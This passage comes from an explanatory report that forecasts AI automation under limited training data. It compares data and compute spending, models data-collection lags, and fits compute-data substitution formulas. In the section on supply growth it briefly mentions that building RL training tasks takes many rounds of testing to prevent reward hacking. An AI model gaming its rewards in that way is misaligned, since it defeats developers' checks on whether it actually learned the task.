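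Zhu and Kang reach the opposite conclusion in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*. They estimate that the combined 2024 revenues of data-labelling companies, such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor, were 3.1 times the compute cost of the final training runs for leading large language models released that year, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1-405B.

Most of the difference comes from the denominator. A final training run produces the released model, but developers use far more compute on experiments, failed attempts and unreleased models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs took about 10% of research compute at OpenAI in 2024, and about 12% and 23% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax over roughly the following year. If final runs took a similar share at the companies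 that Zhu and Kang studied, labelling revenue would be between 30% and 70% of spending on research compute. That range is probably too high, because the labelling companies' revenues include sales to customers unconnected to the models in the comparison.

Zhu and Kang add two case studies with even higher ratios of data cost to compute cost. MiniMax trained its M1 model by reinforcement learning on about 140,000 examples, using about $500,000 of compute. At an assumed $100 per example, the data would have cost $14 million, or 28 times as much. SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries, took $360 of compute and 600 examples that Zhu and Kang value at about $60,000. They note that the data would still cost more than the compute even if their data cost estimates were ten times too high.

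A $360 training run can only adjust a model that someone has already trained at much greater expense, so its ratio is weak evidence of what a leading model costs to build. An example might cost $100 if a person wrote it, but copying a stronger model's answers, known as distillation, is far cheaper. Denain and Wu mention Anthropic's claim that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges from Claude this way, though not necessarily for M1.

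The position paper *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* extends the idea of replacement cost to 64 models released between 2016 and 2024. It estimates what developers would have had to pay people to write the models' training text from scratch. The estimates are 10 to 1,000 times the cost of training the models. Developers did not pay these amounts because the text already existed, so a forecaster should not count them as data spending. They do give an idea of how much data could cost in a domain where nobody has already written the material.

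Some spending on data appears in company accounts as compute. Denain and Wu count the generation of synthetic data (training material written by AI) as part of research compute. Idahl, in *Open LLM Projects Should Allocate More Compute for Data Than Training*, urges developers of open models to devote 80% or more of their development compute to producing, filtering and selecting data, citing reported efficiency gains of six to nine times. A developer who followed this advice might pay no human experts and still spend most of the budget on data. Counting only payments to people and suppliers would then miss almost all of that spending.

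The table gives the ratio that each comparison produces. The percentages for Anthropic use twice its compute spending in the first half of 2026.

| Data spending | Compute in the comparison | Data as a share of compute |
|---|---|---|
| Price of one training task (Barber and Denain) | Five runs on that training task at customer prices (Erdil and colleagues) | 8% to 83% |
| All environments (Greenblatt's guess) | Reinforcement learning only | About 10% |
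| Anthropic's discussed $1 billion | Anthropic's training, research and internal use (Tom's Hardware) | 8% |
| Anthropic's purchases, if $50 million in 2025 (Wing VC) | Anthropic's training, research and internal use | 1% to 2% |
| Labelling revenue in 2024 (Zhu and Kang) | Final training runs only | 310% |
| Labelling revenue in 2024 | All research compute, using Denain and Wu's shares | 30% to 70% |

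Greenblatt's 10% is a guess about reinforcement learning only, so it implies a smaller share of total research compute. Together with the figures for Anthropic, it suggests that spending on environments is between 1% and 10% of research compute, and 5% is a reasonable starting value for the running example. However, compute in Davidson's model and *GATE* means the largest training run, not all research compute. If final runs take 10% to 23% of research compute, data spending at 5% of research compute equals 22% to 50% of the cost of the final run. Entering 5% in either model would therefore make data's share several times too low.

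### How fast the supply can grow

The number of new training tasks grows more slowly than the money spent on them if each one becomes more expensive:

growth in training tasks = growth in spending ÷ growth in cost per training task

Growth figures in this section are annual multiples. For example, if spending triples in a year while the cost of a training task doubles, the spending buys 1.5 times as many tasks.

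Estimates of growth in spending vary widely. Zhu and Kang report that labelling costs rose 88-fold from 2023 to 2024, while compute costs for released models rose 1.3-fold. They attribute most of the rise in labelling costs to Mercor, which reportedly went from $1 million to $100 million in annual revenue faster than any company before it, and they do not expect such growth to continue. The 88-fold figure can't describe total spending on labelling, because Scale AI alone had revenue of about $870 million in 2024, and an extra $99 million at Mercor could not have multiplied the industry's revenue by nearly that much. Scale AI forecast revenue of $2 billion for 2025, 2.3 times its 2024 revenue.

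Spending on environments has grown faster than spending on labelling in general, partly because suppliers switched to environments. A Scale AI manager told Kantrowitz (*Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, 2026) that reinforcement learning accounted for more than half of the company's training work in February 2026, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. Growth from switching soon runs out, because a supplier that already devotes half its work to reinforcement learning can double that share only once more before it must find new people to keep growing.

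Wing VC's figure for growth in spending on environments is three- to fivefold. Anthropic's spending on compute for training, research and internal use grew almost fivefold, from at least $1.20 billion in the first half of 2025 to at least $5.93 billion in the first half of 2026. On these figures, spending on environments has at best kept pace with compute.

The cost of each training task is also rising. Wu's doubling time of six to eight months means that task complexity grows 2.8- to fourfold a year. If cost per task rises at the same rate, a budget that grows three- to fivefold a year buys 0.75 to 1.8 times as many tasks as the year before. The supply of training tasks might therefore barely grow, while the running example, under the rule for text, needed twice as many examples each year.

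Counting training tasks understates progress because a more complex task can teach a model more. For example, one of the 88 problems in Halluminate's public test, which are modelled on real private equity deals, requires the model to revise a contract using 160 files, 21 emails and the minutes of four meetings, and to work out which instructions are the latest. The best of the seven models that Halluminate tested averaged 51% across the problems. A few hundred training tasks as complex as the contract problem might teach a model more than thousands of short exercises. No published measurement shows how much more, so a forecaster has to choose between counting training tasks, which gives growth of up to about 1.8 times a year, and counting the money spent, which gives three to five times a year.

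For office work and software, doubling each year, or about 0.3 OOMs, is a reasonable middle value for the growth rate. Most other domains have no comparable prices or growth rates.

The people Barber and Denain interviewed did not think money or a shortage of experts was the main limit on supply. One founder said that "finding the experts isn't that hard" and that the difficult part is managing them and checking their work. Another said the only thing holding back revenue was the difficulty of producing more training tasks at the required quality. Contractors may have a language model do the work for them, and preventing reward hacking takes many rounds of testing. A researcher complained that many website replicas are too buggy to use for training because people generate the code with AI and do not fix it. AI companies have not disclosed what share of their environments AI builds, so outsiders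 can't tell how much AI has increased the supply of good ones.

Greenblatt values an hour of a decent software engineer's time at about $100, and notes that $1 billion would buy a million environments at $1,000 each. At that hourly rate, $1 billion pays for 10 million hours, or the full-time work of about 5,000 people for a year. In the running example's decomposition, spending on compute grows by about 0.5 OOMs a year, or tenfold in two years. A $1 billion data budget that grew at the same rate would by then be $10 billion, enough to pay 50,000 people for a year. Someone has to check each person's work, and suppliers say they lack that skill.

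Halluminate is a partial counterexample. It has nine employees, and according to Wu its annualised revenue has passed $50 million, all for work already delivered and paid for. That is over $5 million per employee, so a small team with a network of outside experts can supply a lot, measured by value. But Halluminate works only on finance and deliberately serves a small group of laboratories, which Wu considers a strength because it lets the company build up expertise and methods of checking. To cover the whole economy, the industry would need many such companies, each with time to learn its own field.

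Cost alone would not stop developers from building training tasks for most office work. Suppose each work task needs 300 training tasks at $1,000 each and a $300,000 replica of an application, for a total of $600,000. Ten thousand such work tasks would cost $6 billion, about what Anthropic spent on compute for training, research and internal use in half a year. The 300 is a guess, and developers would have to pay for new training tasks as models outgrow the old ones. Even so, the time needed to produce the data is a better reason than its cost to expect delays of years, especially in domains like surgery. A company can find 50,000 software engineers if it pays enough, but hospitals cannot release that many surgeons to grade recordings, and a surgeon's time costs more than $100 an hour.

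## Adding data as a delay

When data collection is limited by time rather than money, a forecaster can keep the compute model unchanged and add a delay after each domain's compute threshold. The calculation uses only dates. Its result depends as much on when collection starts as on how long it takes, but many people quote only the duration.

### Three forms of the lag

Suppose that in the running example one domain, surgery, needs a data project that starts at date S and has length L, which is three years. Effective compute passes the threshold for surgery at the compute date T, the end of year 4.

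A serial lag puts the whole project after the compute:

date of automation = T + L

Adding the delay gives year 7. This is the right approach if nobody can start collecting the data earlier, for example because hospitals refuse to share recordings until they see a model worth training on them.

A parallel lag lets the project and the growth of compute overlap:

date of automation = the later of T and S + L

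If the project starts today, the data is ready in year 3, a year before the compute. AI does the work in year 4, so the data adds no delay. If the project starts in year 3, it ends in year 6. If it starts in year 4, it ends in year 7, as under the serial formula, which is the special case where S equals T. Any start up to year 1 adds no delay, and each year of waiting after that postpones automation by a year. Shortening the project by a year has the same effect as starting it a year sooner.

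A lag can also shrink as AI helps to collect the data, by writing the code for environments, for instance, or checking graders. Suppose the project runs at its normal pace until year 4 and twice as fast afterwards. A project that starts in year 3 gets through one year's work before the speed-up and the remaining two years' work in one year, so it ends in year 5. Some steps won't speed up, however. If the last year consists of following patients to see how they recover, then for a project that starts after the speed-up

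lag = fixed time + remaining work ÷ speed-up

which is 1 + 2 ÷ 2, or two years. Even infinitely fast help would leave a lag of one year.

The table gives the year in which AI does the surgical work under each assumption.

| Project starts | Serial | Parallel | Parallel, pace doubles in year 4 | Parallel, pace doubles but the last year is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 7 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Year 3 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 5.5 |
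| Year 4 | 7 | 7 | 5.5 | 6 |

If AI doubles the pace of work, starting in year 4 instead of year 3 also delays the finish by only half a year rather than a full year, so a company that expects much better AI soon may reasonably wait. Forecasting the start date therefore partly means forecasting what companies will expect.

Data lags matter most in forecasts where effective compute grows fastest. If it grew by 2 OOMs a year instead of 1, it would pass the threshold in year 2, but a project that started today would still end in year 3. Doubling the growth rate would therefore bring automation forward by one year instead of two. At 0.5 OOMs a year, the average that Davidson expects, compute would take eight years to reach the threshold, and a project could start as late as year 5 without delaying automation.

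### Setting a lag for one domain

To estimate L, a forecaster can list the necessary steps (getting access to the data, building environments and graders, waiting for outcomes) and work out which must happen in sequence. For surgery, suppose developers need a year to reach agreements with hospitals, a year to record operations, and another year to follow the last patients. Building a simulator also takes a year, but engineers can do it while the hospitals are recording, so the project takes three years rather than four. These durations are invented, and few domains have published ones.

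Recording people at work may be the quickest step. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimates that 1,000 people who recorded their screens and wore head cameras would produce about 300 years of experience of a job in four months. A hundred people would need more than three years to record the same number of hours. At $100 an hour, either version would cost at most about $67 million, and less if people recorded their normal work.

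The estimate assumes that AI can learn a job from about as much experience as a person needs. Forethought expects this only after AI has taken over AI research and greatly improved the learning methods. It estimates that today's language models are trained on 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person processes in a lifetime. If current methods persist, 300 years of recordings may not be enough.

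Recording more people does not shorten the wait for results that take a long time. Four months of recordings contain no complete example of a year-long project, however many people wear cameras. The useful figure for a domain is the time between an action and the result by which a grader would judge it. A developer can shorten that time by using an earlier sign of success. In surgery, this could be another surgeon's opinion of the video, but the model would then be trained to please that surgeon, who may be wrong about which patients recover. Hiring also cannot speed up data collection when very few people do a job. For skills specific to one role, Forethought expects AI to learn by shadowing the one person who has them, as an apprentice would.

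Access is harder to estimate because it depends on whether the owners of the data want to help. Even willing customers can take months to provide it. Nabeel Qureshi, who worked at the data-analysis company Palantir, describes customers who bought pilots of 8 to 12 weeks, nearly all of which his team spent getting the data. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, an essay from early 2025, quotes his account as evidence that office politics can delay AI more than limits on its abilities do. Other owners refuse access, and Barber and Denain note that Amazon has blocked most AI agents from its site and sued Perplexity, an AI search company, over its shopping tool.

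Forethought takes seriously the risk that companies will refuse to share their records with AI developers, because a company that does so may be handing its competitive advantage to its rivals. It expects two kinds of deal to overcome this. Developers could pay a company more than it could earn from the data itself, or they could train a model on the data for that company's use alone, though an exclusive model would learn more slowly than one trained on many companies' records. Talks could also fail, since companies may overvalue their data, staff may resist being replaced, and several owners may each hold out for a larger share. Overall, Forethought guesses that AI would learn most work in competitive industries within a year of a software intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves its own software. This guess relies on competition, since a company that holds out falls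 behind its rivals. Public hospitals, schools and government offices face much less of that pressure, so a forecaster should assume a longer delay before developers get their data.

### How long gaps have lasted

Past gaps can be used to check these estimates, although their causes are rarely clear. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) has the best-dated comparison for office software. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in the time a skilled person would need) that the model completes half of the time. In March 2025, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes in software, mathematics and science questions. Their horizons were about 50 times shorter when they had to operate a computer through its screen or web pages. Both horizons were doubling at similar rates, and METR estimated that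 computer use was about two years behind. This fits the size of the gap, since a factor of 50 is between five and six doublings, which take just under two years at four months each.

Missing data explains only some of those two years. In OSWorld, a test in which models operate a computer from screenshots, 75% of the failures came from inaccurate mouse clicks. That is a problem with tools or vision, though practice might also fix it. Inaccurate clicking probably does not explain the poor scores on WebArena, where models can read a page's structure instead of looking at it. METR also had to estimate these horizons from overall scores, so the estimates are noisy.

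Developers turned to office work later than to code. The current wave of reinforcement learning began in late 2024 with OpenAI's o1 model, which trained on mathematics and coding problems. Barber and Denain's interviewees reported significant growth in environments for office workflows early in 2026, and one founder expected them to "explode this year". This interval of a little over a year mostly reflects when buyers started rather than how long the environments took to build. METR's comparison ends before this growth, so it cannot show whether the new environments closed the gap. Together, the two cases support a lag of one to two years for office software after code.

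A fixed lag does not fit driving. METR found that the time between failures of Tesla's driver-assistance software doubled only about every 20 months. At that pace a tenfold improvement takes five and a half years, while software engineering horizons, doubling every four months, would improve tenfold in about 13 months. The gap between the two fields therefore grows every year, so any fixed lag that is right today will soon be too short. METR does not say why driving improves so slowly. One plausible reason is that cars must drive many miles to encounter rare hazards, so the examples needed to remove the last failures arrive slowly.

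In robotics, the gap is longer than in office software and had not closed in 2025. Epoch AI compared the training compute of models that control how robots handle objects with that of the largest AI models. In August 2025, the trend for the leading robot models was at about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly 1% of the trend for the largest models. Google had used slightly more than that to train PaLM, a language model, in April 2022, so robotics was more than three years behind. This understates the gap, because the count includes the compute used to train the language and vision models on which developers build robot models. Among the models whose compute Epoch AI could break down, the largest robot-specific portion was about 10²³ FLOP, a third of what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020.

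Several of the companies that build the strongest robot models also train much larger models for other purposes, so Epoch AI concludes that they probably cannot yet use more compute effectively on robots. It names scarce data and limited hardware as possible causes. Its evidence on the role of data comes from public commentary and correspondence with robotics experts, so the diagnosis is plausible but not measured. If it is right, S + L is later than T in the parallel formula for robotics, which means the compute is already available and the date depends only on the data project.

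OpenAI's history shows how much the start date can matter. According to Inference Magazine, the company closed its robotics work in 2021 to focus on language, where the internet provided far more data, and restarted it around the beginning of 2025. OpenAI had no robotics data project during those four years, so a forecaster who treated them as the length of one would be mistaking a business decision for a data delay.

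The Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg, in *How to Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to get through the data behind current language and image models. Ten thousand robots working around the clock would take ten years to log as much. Narrower skills need far less data. Ambi Robotics has collected 200,000 hours, about 23 years, from machines that have sorted 100 million packages, and Goldberg considers this enough to close the gap for one practical class of skills. The delay therefore depends heavily on how broadly the forecaster defines the domain. Parcel sorting may need no further delay, while household robots may need a decade. Simulation could shorten the delay. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI generated 5,704 hours of simulated handling, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, but skills learned in simulation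 often work less well in the real world.

Data delays in laboratory science range from zero to very long. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, learned from a large collection of structures already determined by X-ray crystallography. Scientists had started building the collection for their own purposes long before DeepMind used it, so the delay was zero. Most laboratory work has no such archive. Inference Magazine contrasts it with AI research, where a computer keeps an exact record of every experiment. Biologists describe their methods in prose that follows no standard format, seldom publish failures and record only a small part of what they could. Unrecorded experiments can't be recovered, so for much of this work, collecting the data has to start with recording new experiments.

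Medical outcomes can take months or decades to measure. The malaria vaccine spent 23 years in clinical trials, while the first mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 won approval in nine months. In an essay quoted by Inference Magazine, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that most trials are slow because most drugs barely work, and that large effects are quick to confirm. If he is right, the lag for a medical domain should depend on the size of the differences a model has to learn. An AI would need many patients and a long follow-up to learn which of two similar operations is better, but not to learn to avoid obvious mistakes.

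All of these cases come from fields that somebody chose to measure. METR notes that its tests hardly cover management and nursing, two of the most common highly paid occupations in the United States, and that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, and therefore easy to train on. Lags in untested fields are probably longer. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. If "several" means three, and the slowest fields improve at the same rate as software, doubling every four to seven months, they are between three and six years behind. This range includes every cause of delay, so the part due to data should be smaller.

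### Missing data and slow adoption

Other technologies took much longer to spread than any of these gaps. The first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity did not overtake steam as a source of power in the American economy until 1920. Electric lighting took 30 years to reach half of households, and the personal computer took 30 years from its invention to do the same. A shortage of training data did not cause these delays, so a forecaster who uses them to set a data lag will be wrong by decades.

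A delay comes from data if AI could do the work after one more training run with all the missing data. It comes from adoption if AI can already do the work but people are not using it. Adoption delays do not affect the full-automation date. The data lag should also exclude Davidson's one-year allowance for adjustment.

Driverless cars face delays in both data and adoption. Inference Magazine reported early in 2025 that autonomous cars had 90% fewer crashes than human drivers over a large sample of miles, yet few places had them. Slow adoption was the delay in places where those cars could already drive, but a car that fails on unfamiliar roads still lacks data or ability. A single medical trial can cause both delays, because patients have to recover before anyone knows whether a treatment worked, and regulators then have to review the results. Semaglutide, a drug for diabetes and weight loss,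 took more than a decade to go from its first patents in 2008 to large-scale use. That period included trials, approval and manufacturing, but only the time patients needed to show results belongs in a data lag.

### Counting the same time twice

The most common mistake is to add the full time needed to produce the data to the date when enough compute arrives, even though work on the data has already begun. In finance, for example, OpenAI has reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models as training examples. Suppose that such work takes three years, that one year has passed, and that the compute is still four years away. The data will be ready in two years, so automation has to wait only for the compute, which arrives in year 4. A forecaster who adds three years to the compute date gets year 7 instead. Adding the full delay is justified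 only if there is a specific reason why nobody will start before the compute arrives, such as a law that forbids sharing the records.

A forecaster can also count a lag twice by adding a delay that the trend already includes. A forecast of office automation based on software engineering scores needs to add the one to two years by which office skills trail, but one based on computer-use scores needs no added delay, because those scores already reflect the shortage of environments and so their trend will reach the threshold later. General trends also need no added delay if, as Greenblatt argues, past progress already included the work of getting better data.

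Whether a trend already includes a delay may depend on whether the difficulty arises suddenly or gradually. Forethought considers the point at which human experts can no longer help developers improve data, and developers have to make examples better than any that people can supply. If progress becomes harder all at once at that point, forecasters should add a one-off delay. If data has been getting slightly harder to improve each year as it approached that level, the trend already includes most of the delay. Forethought leans towards the sudden version, but notes that data in many areas is already close to the best that people can produce. If software progress in those areas has not slowed, the effect is probably small.

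### What a fixed lag leaves out

A delay works best for waiting that more spending cannot shorten, such as the year of follow-up after an operation, a growing season, or a lawsuit that has to finish before anyone knows whether the legal advice was good.

For most other work, developers can partly choose how long the project takes. One founder told Barber and Denain that the main thing buyers get from large data suppliers is that "they have the guys", meaning that a supplier can staff a project faster than a laboratory could hire. Laboratories pay for that speed. A forecaster who enters a three-year lag for accounting is assuming how much developers are willing to spend, and the lag stays at three years even if the model predicts that automating accounting is worth trillions of dollars. Suppliers say that management and checking are hard to scale, so the lag should shrink as the budget grows,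 but less than proportionally.

With a fixed lag, the formula also gives no automation until the project is finished. But a model trained on half the recordings might learn the common operations and lack only the rare ones. If the project starts in year 3, AI could be doing much of the routine work in year 5, while the formula gives none until year 6. A forecaster who knows how the work divides can fix this by splitting surgery into two domains with separate lags.

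The shortage may slow each step of progress instead of adding a fixed delay. Forethought illustrates this with an intelligence explosion in which the first step would take four months and the next one month. A bottleneck that makes each step 50% longer turns these into six months and one and a half, so progress still accelerates. In the running example, making each step 50% longer moves full automation from year 4 to year 6, the same as a fixed delay of two years. If compute grows faster, at 2 OOMs a year, full automation arrives in year 3 with the longer steps and in year 4 with the fixed delay.

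A fixed lag does not depend on compute, so the formula gives year 7 for surgery whether compute keeps growing after year 4 or stops. If it keeps growing, effective compute reaches 1,000 times the threshold by year 7. A developer with that much compute could run far more attempts in a simulator, or generate synthetic cases from existing recordings, and might need fewer new recordings.

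## Treating data as an input that compute can partly replace

A forecaster who thinks that extra compute could make up for some of the missing recordings can put data into the threshold rule itself. Economists have a standard formula for two inputs that partly replace each other, the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function. It combines compute and data into a single quantity, E:

E = [½C^ρ + ½D^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (ε − 1) ÷ ε

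Here C is the effective compute in the largest training run and D is the stock of data for one domain. Both equal 1 today. The forecaster compares E, instead of C, with the automation thresholds. In the running example the gap is 4 orders of magnitude, so AI can do all of the domain's work tasks once E reaches 10,000.

The data-compute elasticity, ε, sets how quickly extra compute loses its value when data does not keep up. If compute grows tenfold relative to data, the value of one more unit of compute relative to one more unit of data falls to about a third of its previous level at ε = 2, a tenth at ε = 1, and a hundredth at ε = 0.5. At ε = 0, compute cannot replace data at all, and E is the smaller of the two. If ε is infinite, E is their average. The formula breaks down at exactly ε = 1 because ρ is zero, but E approaches √(C × D) as ε approaches 1. The cross-task elasticity σ, which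 concerns the outputs of work tasks in the economy, is not part of this formula.

### Dates when data grows more slowly than compute

If compute and data both grow tenfold, so does E, whatever the value of ε. The four-year date therefore holds as long as D grows as fast as C. For this comparison, D has to measure how much compute the data can support rather than the number of examples. Under the Chinchilla rule, ten times as much text supports a training run with a hundred times the compute, so it counts as 2 OOMs of D. Reinforcement learning has no such rule. If the supply of training tasks doubles every year, D grows by 0.6 OOMs a year under the text rule, but by only 0.3 if the number of tasks needed grows in proportion to compute. The baseline here is 0.5 OOMs a year.

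| ε | Full automation if D grows 0.5 OOMs a year | Full automation if D stays at today's level |
|---|---|---|
| Infinity | Year 4.3 | Year 4.3 |
| 1 | Year 5.3 | Year 8 |
| 0.95 | Year 5.5 | Year 12.1 |
| 0.77 | Year 6.3 | Never (E stops at about 10) |
| 0.5 | Year 7.4 | Never (E stops at 2) |
| 0 | Year 8 | Never (E stays at 1) |

When ε = 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula simplifies to E = 2 ÷ (1/C + 1/D). At the end of year 4, compute has grown 10,000-fold and data 100-fold, so E is only 198. Under the threshold rule, AI can then do about 66% of work tasks instead of all of them. Compute is so far ahead of data by this point that E is almost exactly twice D and can grow only as fast as data does. For AI to do all tasks, D has to reach about 5,000, which takes 7.4 years from the start.

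Even perfect substitution adds a delay of 0.3 years. E is an average of the two inputs, and data contributes almost nothing to it by year 4, so compute has to reach nearly 20,000 for E to reach 10,000. This delay comes from weighting each input by one half and has no significance for forecasts.

### When the supply of data stops growing

The assumption that the supply of data is fixed is nearly true for ordinary web text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) puts the growth of web text at 3% a year, while the compute developers use for pre-training (the first stage, in which a model learns from general text) grows fourfold a year.

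At ε = 1, frozen data halves the speed of progress but never stops it. E is the square root of compute, so it gains half an OOM a year and crosses the gap in eight years. Below 1, ρ is negative, and the term C^ρ shrinks towards zero as compute grows. Only the data term remains, and E cannot rise above

ceiling = 2^(ε ÷ (1 − ε)) × D

When ε is below 1, full automation can still arrive if the ceiling on E is above the threshold. At ε = 0.95, the ceiling is more than 500,000, and E reaches 10,000 after about 12 years. For a 4-OOM gap, the ceiling blocks full automation only when ε is below about 0.93. This cut-off is 0.77 for a 1-OOM gap and 0.96 for an 8-OOM gap, so a forecaster who is unsure of the gap is also unsure whether a halt in data collection would delay full automation or prevent it permanently.

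The result also depends on setting both inputs to 1 today in every domain, which assumes that compute and data are in balance. If ε is 0.5 and a domain already has ten times as much data as its compute can use well, compute alone could raise E 11-fold from its present level, instead of twofold. In a domain with a hundredth of the data it needs, unlimited compute would raise E by only 1%. Robotics may be in that position, if Epoch AI is right that companies cannot yet use more compute effectively there.

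The weights matter as much as ε does. A weight of one half on data means that 1% more data, with no more compute, raises E by 0.5% today. If a developer buys both inputs until the last dollar spent on each is equally useful, the weights equal the shares of its spending. Data spending equal to 5% of spending on research compute implies a weight of about 5%. Data spending equal to 22% to 50% of the cost of the final training run alone implies a weight between 18% and 33%.

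With a 5% weight on data and D growing by 0.5 OOMs a year, full automation comes in year 4.2 instead of 6.3 at ε = 0.77, and in year 5.4 instead of 7.4 at ε = 0.5. If data is frozen, the ceiling on E at ε = 0.77 rises from 10 to more than 20,000, and full automation arrives after about six years instead of never. At ε = 0.5 it still never arrives, because the ceiling is 20. These results depend on the weights as well as ε, so a forecaster who reports only ε leaves out part of the assumption.

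### Deriving ε from a scaling law

Scaling laws offer a way to estimate ε from training experiments. Researchers often write a model's loss, the measure of its prediction errors, as a sum of one term that shrinks with data and another that shrinks with compute or model size. Leaving out the errors that no amount of either can remove,

loss = αD^(−a) + βC^(−b)

ε compares two changes that occur when a developer swaps data for compute while keeping the loss the same. It is the percentage change in the ratio C/D, divided by the percentage change in the value of an extra unit of data relative to an extra unit of compute.

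Let u = aαD^(−a) and v = bβC^(−b), which are the reductions in loss from a 1% increase in data and in compute, both in hundredths. If compute rises by 1%, data can fall by v/u percent without changing the loss, so C/D rises by 1 + v/u percent. The relative value of an extra unit of data is proportional to C^(b+1) ÷ D^(a+1), so it rises by (1 + b) + (1 + a)v/u percent. Dividing the first change by the second gives

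ε = (u + v) ÷ [(1 + b)u + (1 + a)v]

Since a and b are positive, the denominator is always larger than the numerator, so ε is below 1. If a = b, the formula reduces to 1 ÷ (1 + a). In that case, the scaling law is the CES formula in another form, with ρ = −a and weights equal to each term's share of the loss. An exponent of 0.3 gives the row for ε = 0.77 in the table above.

*The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) gives 0.3 to 0.5 as typical exponents for dataset size, which would put ε between 0.67 and 0.77. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) fits a law of this kind to language models that saw each piece of text once. The fitted exponents are 0.28 for model size and 0.44 for data, so ε lies between 0.70 and 0.78. According to this fit, when a model with 600 million parameters is trained on 12 billion tokens, about half of its avoidable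 loss comes from its limited size and half from its limited data.

That supports the equal weights, but spending supports a weight closer to 5%. The two differ partly because developers got most of their text almost free, so their spending on it is a poor measure of how much it contributed. Spending is a better guide in domains where developers have to buy nearly all of the data.

The derivation has two weaknesses. First, compute in these experiments mostly means model size, but compute can also be used to train for longer or generate new examples. Second, the sum of two shrinking terms always gives an ε below 1, whatever the experiments show. A forecaster who uses the derivation has therefore assumed that data and compute are complements in this sense, and the experiments only determine how far below 1 ε is.

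### An estimate from image recognition

*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct estimates of how data and computing trade off when a firm adapts an existing model to its own work. Li and colleagues needed these estimates to work out when a firm should automate only part of a job. They pre-trained a Swin Transformer, an image-recognition model, on 500 categories from the ImageNet picture collection, then trained it further on categories it had not seen. They tested 80 combinations of category count (2, 10, 100 or 500), data (five amounts from 13 to 1,300 pictures per category) and model size (four sizes from 7,300 to 88 million parameters).

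Li and colleagues' law has three terms, for data, training steps and model size, and its exponents depend on the number of categories. It explains 96% of the variation in results they had not used to fit it. They used the law to calculate the elasticity of substitution between each pair of inputs. Between data and training steps, it is 0.98 for two categories and falls steadily to 0.69 for 500. The figures for data and model size are almost the same. They conclude that compute replaces data easily in simple tasks, but that in complex ones a firm has to expand all three inputs together.

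The formula in their appendix does not produce the values in their table. It is a weighted average of 1 + a and 1 + b, so it can give only values above 1, but every value in the table is below 1. They also describe lower values as a sign of stronger complementarity, which is the standard interpretation. The table therefore contains the reciprocal of the printed formula, and a forecaster can read values below 1 as meaning that the inputs are complements.

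The printed formula also has a sign error, raising data and training steps to the powers a and b where the derivation requires −a and −b. This makes the training-step term much larger than the data term, so the result is close to 1 ÷ (1 + a) at every level of complexity. With the paper's fitted parameters, the textbook formula gives an ε of about 0.88 for two categories and 0.68 for 500. The main finding still holds, but the simple tasks are further from ε = 1 than the table suggests.

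Even the corrected figure for two categories is uncertain. Li and colleagues calculated it for a training set of 100,000 pictures, but their largest two-category experiment used 2,600. With two categories, the exponent on data is only 0.02, so more pictures hardly improve the model and there is little for compute to replace.

The results from Li and colleagues also bear on the weights. For a mid-sized system, data accounts for about a quarter of the combined response to the three inputs when there are two categories, and about 4% when there are 500. Complex image recognition therefore combines a lower ε with a very small weight on data, and the two have opposite effects on the forecast date. We don't know how far these results apply to work unlike image classification, such as running a sales office. Li and colleagues do not claim that their law holds far outside the range they tested.

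### Experiments on limited and repeated text

Language-model researchers have studied a different trade: what a developer gains by spending more compute on the same text. The simplest method is to train on it several times. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues proposed the first widely used rule for the value of repetition:

effective data = U × [1 + R*(1 − e^(−R/R*))]

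U is the amount of unique text, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a constant fitted to the experiments. The first few extra passes are nearly as good as new text, but effective data cannot exceed U × (1 + R*) however many passes a developer adds. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) summarises the 2023 results as negligible losses up to about four passes, useful gains up to about 16 and none beyond 40.

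The CES formula gives a ceiling of this kind when ε is below 1. Later experiments also find a ceiling, at least when data is repeated, but their results differ on how high it is and what changes it.

Qin and colleagues trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters and found that the ceiling falls as models get larger. With 20 tokens of text per parameter, their fitted formula allows repetition to add the equivalent of about four extra copies of the text for a 600-million-parameter model, but only about one and a half for a 7-billion-parameter model. The second figure extrapolates to a model more than ten times larger than any they trained, and the largest commercial models are far larger still. If the pattern holds, compute becomes a worse replacement for data as training runs grow, and a forecast with a constant ε is too optimistic about the later years.

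Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repeated data without relying on a fitted law. They trained models of 23 million to 361 million parameters on web text for up to 16 passes and compared each run with others that used only fresh text. A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. The average value of the repeated tokens fell to half that of a fresh token after four or five passes when the model saw up to 20 training tokens per parameter, and after about ten when it saw 300.

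Qin and colleagues find that repeating data is worth less when there are more tokens per parameter, whereas Chai and Xiong find that it is worth more. Chai and Xiong argue that calculating the value backwards from a fitted law magnifies small errors, and when they tried it on their own runs, the trend disappeared. Direct measurement is safer, though it leaves out models of commercial size. The two studies agree when the stock of data is fixed, which is the case that matters for a forecast. In Chai and Xiong's runs on a fixed amount of text, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to four for one with 2 billion.

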